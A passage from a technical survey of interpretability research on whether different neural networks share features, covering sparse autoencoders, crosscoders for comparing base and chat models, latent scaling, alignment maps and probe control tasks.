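| Result | 1.23% (GPT2-medium), 4.16% (GPT2-small), 1.26% (Pythia-160M) | 0.46 for neurons, 0.72 for dictionary features |

Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron in the first copy with every neuron, in every layer, of each other copy over 100 million tokens, and recorded its highest correlation in each copy. A neuron's excess correlation is the average of these highest correlations minus a baseline from randomly rotated layers. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, which is 1.27 percent, though the paper prints 1.23. The paper's headline range of 1 to 5 percent covers all three results.

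Some of the unmatched neurons almost certainly correspond to features that the copies share. The universal neurons included ones for 18 of the 26 letters, each responding to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Probably all five copies also represent the other eight letters, but no single neuron tracks any of those letters closely enough in every copy to pass the threshold. It would be strange if the copies shared 18 letters and differed on the rest.

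The distribution of activations also suggests that most neurons are mixtures of features. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare property. The other neurons had an almost normal distribution, which results from adding up many small unrelated contributions. A mixture in one copy has a counterpart only if another copy mixes the same features in the same proportions. Two copies with identical sets of features could therefore have hardly any matching neurons if they mix those features differently.

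Bricken and colleagues' comparison is more telling because it uses the same two transformers and changes only the unit. At a cutoff of 0.7, at least half of the dictionary features in the first copy would have a match in the second, but fewer than half of the neurons would. A researcher who searched only the neurons would conclude that the copies had much less in common than the dictionaries show. The comparison is not entirely even, since each dictionary feature has 4,096 candidates to choose from and each neuron has only 512. We also can't compare the neurons' median of 0.46 with Gurnee and colleagues' percentages, because the median has no baseline subtracted.

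Gurnee and colleagues distinguish whether two networks give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. They measure whether individual neurons do the same job, but universality of features is closer to representing the same information. A low share of matching neurons is therefore good evidence that networks use their neurons differently, but weak evidence that they have different features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the study with dictionaries, which are more likely to contain a model's true features.

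Comparing dictionary features instead of individual units doesn't solve the problem, because a poor match can come from the dictionaries. Half of Bricken and colleagues' dictionary features had a best match with a correlation below 0.72. They suggest that the dictionaries may have split features differently or that the transformers may have learned different features. The correlations don't show which explanation is correct.

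### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary describes only the part of the activations that it can reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. It kept 94.5 percent with 131,072 entries, in a run they describe as an extreme example. B's base64 feature could be in the part that B's dictionary fails to reconstruct, so searching the entries would not find it.

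Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from each of several models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each vector. They then fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation. On held-out data, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The rest of the network could still make full use of a base64 direction in such a subspace, even though the direction would be missing from the dictionary.

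A larger dictionary helps with only part of this. In the middle layers, the error that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed. The larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones. So if B's SAE reconstructs base64 strings poorly, a wider SAE of the same type may too.

The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other SAE, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. The differences are small, but they suggest that the predictable part contains more of the features that the original SAE had not yet learned. Both parts affected the model roughly in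 proportion to their size.

To test whether B represents base64 even though its dictionary lacks the feature, one can train one probe on the full activations and another on the reconstructions. If only the first can recognise base64, then B represents it and the dictionary has left it out. This is better than training a probe on the error vectors, where a positive result would be ambiguous. The reconstructions that Engels and colleagues studied were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, so the error probably contains a trace of features that the dictionary does have.

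### Rare features

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that SAEs learn rare features slowly because, for an isolated feature, the average training signal for its dictionary direction is proportional to how often the feature occurs. If two dictionary entries are equally wrong, but one's feature appears on one token in 1,000 and the other's on one in 100,000, the second receives an average correction a hundredth the size.

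In the bird photographs with labelled attributes used in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few of the birds have purple underparts. The researchers retrieved four images for the SAE entry that was supposed to match this attribute, and none showed it. They conclude that the SAE had too few examples to learn an entry for it.

Larger dictionaries recover rarer features, but they also make accidental matches more likely. In the bird study, even an untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the researchers increased its dictionary from 128 to 4,096 entries. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts within a particular domain. For base64, a researcher could train B's SAE on text with far more encoded strings than usual, which would raise the feature's frequency without enlarging the dictionary.

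A rare feature is both more likely to be absent from B and more likely to be missed if it is there. Suppose that a frequent feature has a 10 percent chance of being absent from B and a 20 percent chance of being missed if present, while a rare one has a 50 percent chance of being absent and a 90 percent chance of being missed if present. With a false match rate of 5 percent, a failed match raises the probability of absence from 10 to 35 percent for the frequent feature, but only from 50 to 51 percent for the rare one. The researcher should be more confident that the rare feature is absent, but had almost all of that confidence before the search.

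### Another layer or another token

B may also represent base64 somewhere the researcher did not look. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with those in every layer and found that the best match was usually at a similar depth. It therefore makes sense to start with the corresponding layer, but networks with different numbers of layers have no exact correspondence. A feature can also be spread across neighbouring components. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs on the components that feed into a layer of Gemma 2 9B could predict 6 to 10 percent of what that layer's own SAE had left out.

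Activation correlation compares units token by token, so it can also miss a match between units that fire on neighboring tokens. Arabic characters, for example, often take up two tokens. The main Arabic entry in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary fires only on the last token of such a character, and another entry fires on the first. Suppose A's SAE has learned only the last-token entry and B's only the first-token entry. Both respond to Arabic script, but they never fire together on these characters, so their correlation there is slightly negative. Shifting one network's activations by a token would reveal the match.

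Some neurons have this delay because of what they compute rather than how a script is spelled. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire when the previous token has some property, such as containing a comma. A search for a comma detector that compares activations on the same token in both networks would miss them. Base64 usually runs over many tokens, so a researcher could avoid the problem there by comparing the highest activation within each string instead of the activation on each token.

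### One dictionary for several networks

Instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several networks at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models that had learned in different ways. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labelled photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 entries. At each training step, the researchers pick one model *i* at random, encode its activations, and reconstruct the activations of all three models from the result:

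$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A_j-E_i(A_i)\,D_j\big\rVert_F$$

Here $A_j$ holds the activations of model *j* on a batch of images, $E_i$ is the encoder of model *i*, and $D_j$ is the decoder of model *j*. All three models must share entry 500, so it needs no matching or alignment map.

To see which entries the models shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each entry fired for each model and computed a *firing entropy*, which is 1 if an entry fires equally often for all three and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 entries scored 1, and few scored below 0.2. But an entry can fire equally often for all three models but on different images, so the researchers also measured how often all three activated an entry on the same part of the same image. For the roughly 100 most important entries, this happened on 50 to 80 percent of firings. Over a wider set, the average was 27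 percent for DINOv2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP. The models share a core of important concepts, but they agree less on the rest than the entropy suggests.

The joint dictionary also had many entries without a match in the separate ones. Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each model and paired its entries one-to-one with those of the joint dictionary. Only 38 percent of the joint entries had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their partner for ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training may miss. This is plausible because learning a concept that all three models represent reduces three reconstruction errors at once, so joint training is more likely to learn it.

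The percentages alone don't show that joint training adds something, because this is itself an argument from failed matches. Two ordinary SAEs with different seeds can also have no match for most of their entries, as Paulo and Belrose found on a language model with a stricter cutoff. To show that it does, the researchers would need to compare two separate SAEs on the same image model and find a higher overlap. The 1,000 entries that fired together most often had better matches, with an average cosine of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. So separate SAEs seem least likely to miss the concepts that the models share most clearly.

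Thasarathan and colleagues also found entries that fired only for DINOv2. Some responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, some to scenes tilted left or right, and some to the top faces of boxes or the rims of domes. They attribute these to DINOv2's training, which rewards it for representing different views of an image consistently. Other entries fired only for SigLIP, including one that responded both to star shapes and to the word "star" on signs and bottle caps.

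An inactive entry for SigLIP is stronger evidence here that the model lacks the feature than an ordinary failed match would be. At least half of the loss for SigLIP's encoder comes from reconstructing the other two models. If SigLIP's activations contained a direction for converging lines, its encoder could have used that direction to activate the entry and reconstruct DINOv2's activations more accurately. Training therefore in effect searches for any direction in SigLIP that carries the information, not just for a matching entry. The search is limited because each encoder may activate only a fixed number of entries at once, and activating others may have reduced the loss more.

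It also covered only the final layer of each model. SigLIP might represent converging lines in an earlier layer and discard them by the end, because they help little in matching an image with its caption. Training a probe for converging lines on each of SigLIP's layers would show whether it ever represents them.

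## Shared features reported as unique to a chat model

Training one dictionary on several models at once removes the matching step, but a shared feature can still look as if only one model has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces a case of this from the training loss to the models' behaviour. The paper compares a base model, which continues text, with a chat model made from it by *fine-tuning*, a shorter second round of training on conversations. Researchers use such comparisons, called *model diffing*, to try to find what fine-tuning added.

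A chat model should be easy to compare with its base model. Its training started from the base model's weights, so the two have the same layers, process the same tokens and probably have nearly the same axes. If a comparison fails to match a feature that both models have, the likely cause is the tool used to compare them.

### One dictionary, two sets of directions

The tool was a *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. For each token, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models together and computes a single activation for each dictionary entry. It then reconstructs each model with that model's own directions:

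$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}+\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big)$$

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\approx\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}\approx\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a model's activation vector, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the directions along which entry *j* reads and writes. If entry 500 responds to base64, it fires with the same strength for both models, but its two directions may differ in angle and in length. Training minimises

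$$L=\lVert\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is a reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Length is costly, so if an entry helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took a direction of near-zero length in one model as the sign of a feature exclusive to the other. Minder and colleagues write the criterion as a relative norm:

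$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

The value is 1 if only the chat direction has nonzero length, 0 if only the base direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Minder and colleagues call an entry "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They count entries between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those up to 0.1 as "base-only".

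Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths of the entries' decoder vectors fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand entries exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive entries were not readily interpretable, and they presented the result as preliminary, although the clean separation makes it look like a fact about the two models.

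*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on the same team, gave more reason for doubt. Exclusive entries fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The team reproduced the difference in firing rate with synthetic data in which they knew every feature. Exclusive entries fired more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 entries, but not with 450 features and 4,096 entries. An entry for a shared feature reduces the error in two models, so when entries are scarce, an exclusive entry has to explain more of its single model to be worth including. How the exclusive entries behaved therefore depended on the size of the dictionary as well as on the models.

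### How the penalty hides a shared feature

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the loss can label a shared feature "chat-only". In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty erases a direction that is weak but real. Suppose that a feature always contributes 5 units to the chat model's activations and 2 to the base model's, and that no other entry helps to reconstruct it. If the crosscoder reconstructs *u* units in the chat model and *v* in the base model, this entry's part of the loss is

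$$(5-u)^2+(2-v)^2+\lambda(u+v)$$

The minimum is at *u* = 5 − λ/2 and *v* = 2 − λ/2, except that neither can fall below zero. With λ = 4, the penalty subtracts 2 from each contribution, so the crosscoder reconstructs 3 units in the chat model and none in the base model. The true contributions would give a relative norm of 0.8, outside the chat-only range, but the trained crosscoder gives 1.

This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it treated the two directions as one long vector, the penalty would be λ√(*u*² + *v*²), and a very small *v* beside a large *u* would add almost nothing to it. Training would then never push *v* all the way to zero while the base model had some of the feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version of the penalty produces no exclusive features. So the clean groups depend on adding the lengths, which Lindsey and colleagues recommend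 for finding features specific to a model.

In *latent decoupling*, other entries reconstruct the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues give an example, to which we add numbers. Both models represent a concept along the same direction, with length and strength 1. The concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on another 20. The natural description has one shared entry, one chat-only entry and one base-only entry. But two entries reconstruct the activations just as well if one covers every occurrence in the chat model and the other covers every occurrence in the base model.

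| | Three entries | Two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, with λ = 1 | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Active entries, added up over tokens | 100 | 160 |
| Firings of the "chat-only" entry where the base model also has the concept | 0 of 20 | 60 of 80 |

One entry with two directions incurs the same penalty as two entries with one direction each. The two-entry solution also frees a place in the dictionary for something else. Its "chat-only" entry has no base direction, yet the base model has the concept on three quarters of the tokens where the entry fires. Here the dictionary has divided the feature by model, whereas splitting divides a feature by subject matter.

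Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a trained crosscoder. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only entry, the chat-only entry's chat direction and the base-only entry's base direction had a cosine above 0.9. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had produced a similar result in synthetic data, where features that both models had, but that often fired in only one model at a time, appeared as exclusive entries for each model. They suggest this partly explains why their comparisons of real models gave nearly equal numbers of exclusive entries for the two models.

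### Latent scaling

If the base model really lacks a chat-only feature, the feature should be useless for explaining the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues test this with *latent scaling*. They take the entry's activations and its chat direction, and find the single multiplier that brings them closest to the base activations, summed over tokens *t*:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\big\lVert\mathbf{h}_t^{\text{base}}-\beta f_{j,t}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\big\rVert^2
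=\frac{\sum_t f_{j,t}\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t^{\text{base}}\big)}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_t f_{j,t}^2}$$

They fit a second multiplier to the chat activations and divide the first by the second, $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, in the decoupling example and 2/5, or 0.4, in the shrinkage example. The relative norm is 1 in both examples.

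Minder and colleagues cannot tell from the ratio what went wrong, so they repeat the fit on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction and the error. If decoupling has occurred, other entries have already reconstructed the concept, so it shows up in the base model's reconstruction. Shrinkage leaves the concept unreconstructed, so it shows up in the error. The decoupling example has a reconstruction ratio of 0.75 and an error ratio of 0, while the shrinkage example has ratios of 0 and 0.4. They accept an entry as truly chat-specific only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so each example fails one condition.

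A high ratio does not prove that both models have the same feature, because directions overlap in superposition. Another feature of the base model may point partly the same way and fire on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues calibrate for this by comparing the ratios of chat-only entries with those of entries the crosscoder classes as shared.

### Gemma 2 2B and its chat model

For their main experiment, they trained a crosscoder with 73,728 entries on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. They used the relative norm to classify 3,176 entries as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared. They then applied latent scaling on 50 million tokens. Of the chat-only entries, 2,132 (67 percent) had a ratio above 0.6. That cutoff is lenient, since the shrinkage example would pass it.

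The crosscoder's miss rate was nevertheless low. If we use latent scaling to decide which entries are shared, the crosscoder wrongly marked 2,132 of about 55,700 shared entries as chat-only, or just under 4 percent, compared with 58 percent for separate SAEs on Pythia-160M. Two thirds of the chat-only labels were still wrong because the two models have so much in common. Only 1,044 chat-only entries passed the check, so the odds that a random entry was really chat-only were about 1 to 53. A chat-only label multiplies these odds by at most 26, to about 1 to 2.

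The false entries also tended to be hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each entry and scored how well the description predicted where the entry fires. The chat-only entries with the highest ratios scored much worse than those with the lowest. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues had such trouble interpreting their exclusive entries.

To rule out a quirk of their own training run, Minder and colleagues repeated the check on a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same two models. This smaller crosscoder had 16,384 entries, of which 265 were chat-only. About 18 percent of the chat-only entries had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the middle 95 percent of shared entries. The error ratios were even higher than in the first crosscoder, so shrinkage seems to have caused more of the false chat-only labels in this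 one. Some chat-only entries passed both tests.

They also tested four other pairs of models. In the table, the L1 crosscoder is the one with the penalty described above, and BatchTopK is a variant with a different sparsity rule. An entry fails if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Comparison | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: of these, fail | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: of these, fail |
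|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | none |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after extra training in reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | none |

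The L1 crosscoder did worst in the last two comparisons, where the further training was narrowest. This fits the calculation with odds, because when there are fewer real differences, errors make up a larger share of the reported ones.

### Changing the sparsity rule

The BatchTopK crosscoder does not penalize the length of directions. For a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the *nk* strongest activations, weighted by the combined length of each entry's two directions, and sets the rest to zero. A weak base direction can therefore remain as long as it improves the reconstruction. The limit on active entries also discourages decoupling, which in the example above uses 160 active entries where 100 would do. Minder and colleagues chose *k* = 100 so that both crosscoders had about 100 active entries per token.

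With BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty, the number of chat-only entries for Gemma fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of the 134 failed latent scaling. Yet by the strict standard of a ratio below 0.2, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 entries specific to the chat model, while the L1 crosscoder had 13. The L1 crosscoder had therefore made the models look more different than they were, and represented the real differences poorly. Later work has adopted BatchTopK too. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it because the L1 penalty can make shared features look model-specific.

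Latent scaling and the relative norm both describe how activations are built up, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added the contributions of a chosen set of entries, along their chat directions, to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the entries carry what fine-tuning added, the gap between the two sets of predictions should close.

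They ranked the BatchTopK entries by relative norm and took the top 3,176 to match the number of chat-only entries in the L1 crosscoder, although only 134 BatchTopK entries count as chat-only. On the second to tenth tokens of the model's replies, the more exclusive half of this set closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 entries by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had captured about the same difference in behaviour, but relative norm did not identify which entries captured it.

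Many of the surviving entries were also interpretable. One fires when a user asks the model about its own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false claims by the user, to requests for harmful instructions, or to stereotypes. When Minder and colleagues activated the entry for harmful requests while the chat model answered a question about making cheese, the model began by refusing. About 40 percent of the chat-only entries fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A base model has presumably seen few of these markers in training, so it plausibly lacks such features.

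Some real differences between the models are also missing from the dictionary. Over whole replies, all the BatchTopK entries together closed 59 percent of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared entries. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. It counts as 1.2, so it is selected over an exclusive entry that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Selecting the strongest entries separately for each model removed the bias. This produced more chat-only entries but also more decoupling, and no more genuine chat-specific entries.

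The two zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that medical or reasoning training added nothing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested this kind of failure on ten models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. A method succeeded if it found an entry that could be linked to the new behaviour both by the text on which the entry fired and by steering. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for five of the ten models with *k* = 200 and four with *k* = 400, while the paper's own method succeeded for all ten. In the terms used for matching, BatchTopK lowers the miss rate and raises the false match rate. Reserving some entries for each model shifts both rates back. On synthetic data, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) found that this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually also reported more false ones.

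### New features, or old ones in new places

Even an entry that passes all of these tests may not be a new feature. Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation of their work is that they cannot distinguish a feature the chat model learned during fine-tuning from one that the base model already had and that now fires on different text.

The entry for false claims shows how this could happen. Suppose that the base model represents falsehood when it reads an article debunking a rumour, but not when a user gets a fact wrong in conversation, and that fine-tuning extends the same direction to conversations. The crosscoder could then learn an entry that fires only on false claims by users. On those tokens the base activations contain nothing along the entry's direction, so its ratio is close to 0, its base direction has almost no length, and adding it to the base model's activations brings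 the predictions closer to the chat model's. These results would all be correct, even though the base model already has the feature and uses it when reading articles.

The 109 pairs of entries with nearly identical directions suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In about 60 percent of them, the two entries fired mainly on different text, and some almost never fired strongly together. Minder and colleagues read these as concepts that both models encode in the same way but use in different contexts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared entries had directions that hardly agreed between the base and fine-tuned models. Lindsey and colleagues thought the fine-tuned model might be using an existing concept in a new way.

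Latent scaling can't determine whether the base model shares the feature, because it fits the base model's activations only where the chat-only entry fires. A researcher would have to run the base model on other text that involves false claims and check whether its activations extend along the same direction.

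## When a difference can be explained away

Rotated axes, split features, superposition and sparsity penalties can all hide features that two networks share. A defender of universality could therefore blame the method for every failed match, and then no search could count as evidence against universality.

This objection is too strong as it stands. Chughtai and colleagues refuted strong universality for small networks, where they could list every possible feature. Even in a language model, a defender of universality can blame only so many failed matches on the search, because researchers can estimate its miss rate *m*, the fraction of features present that it fails to find.

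Two other ways to defend universality are harder to answer because they change what counts as a match. A defender can allow a more flexible alignment map between the networks, or describe the feature more abstractly, so that two different features count as versions of one. Both are sometimes right, but a flexible enough map or an abstract enough description would make all networks count as alike.

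### From permutations to arbitrary functions

To fit an alignment map, researchers choose a family of functions and look for the function in it that fits best. The usual families are nested, so each row of this table includes the maps in the rows above it. Rotations here include reflections.

| Family | What the map preserves | Adjustable numbers in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The activations of each single neuron | None, only a choice of order |
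| Rotation | Lengths and angles, so also cosine similarities between features | 130,816 |
| Invertible linear map | Which properties a weighted sum of neurons can read | 262,144 |
| Any invertible function | Only which inputs have different activations | No limit |

A larger family of maps lowers the miss rate, but it also raises the false match rate *f*. Suppose base64 text moves A's activations by 5 units along some direction and B's by only 0.01. After the best rotation, B's signal is still 500 times weaker than A's. A linear map can scale it up 500 times so that the two match, but this match doesn't show whether B's later layers respond to such a weak signal.

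If we allow any function as the map from network B's activations to network A's, we can find a perfect counterpart in B for every feature of A, even if B's weights are random. This only requires that B's activations are different for every input text. The function can then work out the text from B's activations, run A on that text, and return A's activations.

### What an unrestricted map can align

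Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher picks an intermediate variable of the algorithm and fits a map from the network's activations to new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They then replace those coordinates with their values from another input, map the result back to activations, and run the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the resulting output matches the algorithm's prediction.

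The theorem is that, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. It assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that for each output every layer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable in practice.

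They also tried fitting such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia models they tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map reached perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. Rotations reached nearly perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

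Networks with random weights have learned no features, so the success rate on them estimates *f*. For these nonlinear maps, that rate is close to 1, so a match is no evidence that the network learned anything.

The maps did fail one further test. When the researchers fitted them on some names and tested them on others, accuracy was low. A map that had found how the network tracks the order of names should have worked for any names. The researchers conclude that generalisation to new inputs should play a crucial role in such analyses, but they give no general rule for how flexible a map should be. A linear map may miss a property that a network represents nonlinearly, and a map flexible enough to find it may also seem to find properties that the network does not represent.

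### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

A search restricted to linear maps can still produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested for a feature that no competent model of English should have, one that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". A model distinguishes men from women along one direction and controls the number of the verb along another. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate that passes the causal test.

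This can happen in just two dimensions. Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the verb is singular when the second number is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" is at (−1, −1) and "the woman" is at (1, −1). A linear map can define a coordinate that depends only on the first number, but adds (1, 1) to the activation when we raise it by 1. Copying the woman's value of this coordinate into the man's sentence adds (2, 2), which moves the activation to (1, 1), where the verb is plural.

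A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. The best direction is halfway between the two axes, which moves "the man" only to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. A rotation can shift the verb coordinate by at most half the distance between the genders, while a linear map can shift it by any amount. Rotations are therefore safer, but they could also cross that border if the genders were further apart. Such false features provably exist under fairly mild conditions for linear maps and under stricter ones for rotations.

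They then found such features in real models, using maps that rotate the activations and then apply another linear map to only two coordinates. The gender-to-number feature appeared in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found a feature for whether the last digits of two numbers add up to ten or more, which means carrying a one. This feature looks much more believable, and changing it changed the tens digit of the model's answer, as it should.

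However, removing both coordinates from Llama lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the coordinates to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

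Even if a fitted linear map finds A's base64 feature in B, and swapping it changes B's output as predicted, B may not use any such feature. A separate test is to remove the direction and check whether B gets worse at base64. The false carry feature largely failed this test.

### Control tasks

The same trade-off came up earlier with probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a property from its training examples even if the network has not organised its activations around that property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It might do so by memorising that "walk" is a verb, an example given in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The researcher therefore builds a *control task* in two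 steps:

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech.
2. Relabel the whole text, giving each occurrence of a word its assigned label.

A probe of the same design then trains on the new labels as a control task, which it can learn only by memorising words. The design's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that labelled parts of speech with similar accuracy.

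A probe for base64 in network B could succeed by memorizing individual tokens, because some tokens occur almost only in base64 strings. A control task would label each token "base64" or "other" at random, in the real proportions. If the probe did as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success would not show that B treats base64 strings as a group.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe, not the network, can account for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored about 94 percent on real parts of speech and 74 percent on random ones. By selectivity, the gap between these scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. If the probe alone had learned the random labels, it should have learned them equally well from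 any representations. But a network that keeps track of which word it is reading makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

A control rules out only the alternative explanation it imitates, so researchers may need several. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by using differences between those states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes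 beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### One dictionary for several language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) fits flexible maps on a larger scale so that one dictionary can describe several language models. The dictionary has 32,768 entries and was trained on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with one to two billion parameters. As in the joint dictionary for image models, each model has its own encoder and decoder. Researchers can add a new model later by training only its encoder and decoder while everything else stays frozen.

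The shared dictionary explained 80 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83 percent for a separate SAE on each. It also made the models look much more alike:

| Comparison | Median correlation between paired entries |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs on two different models | 0.45 |
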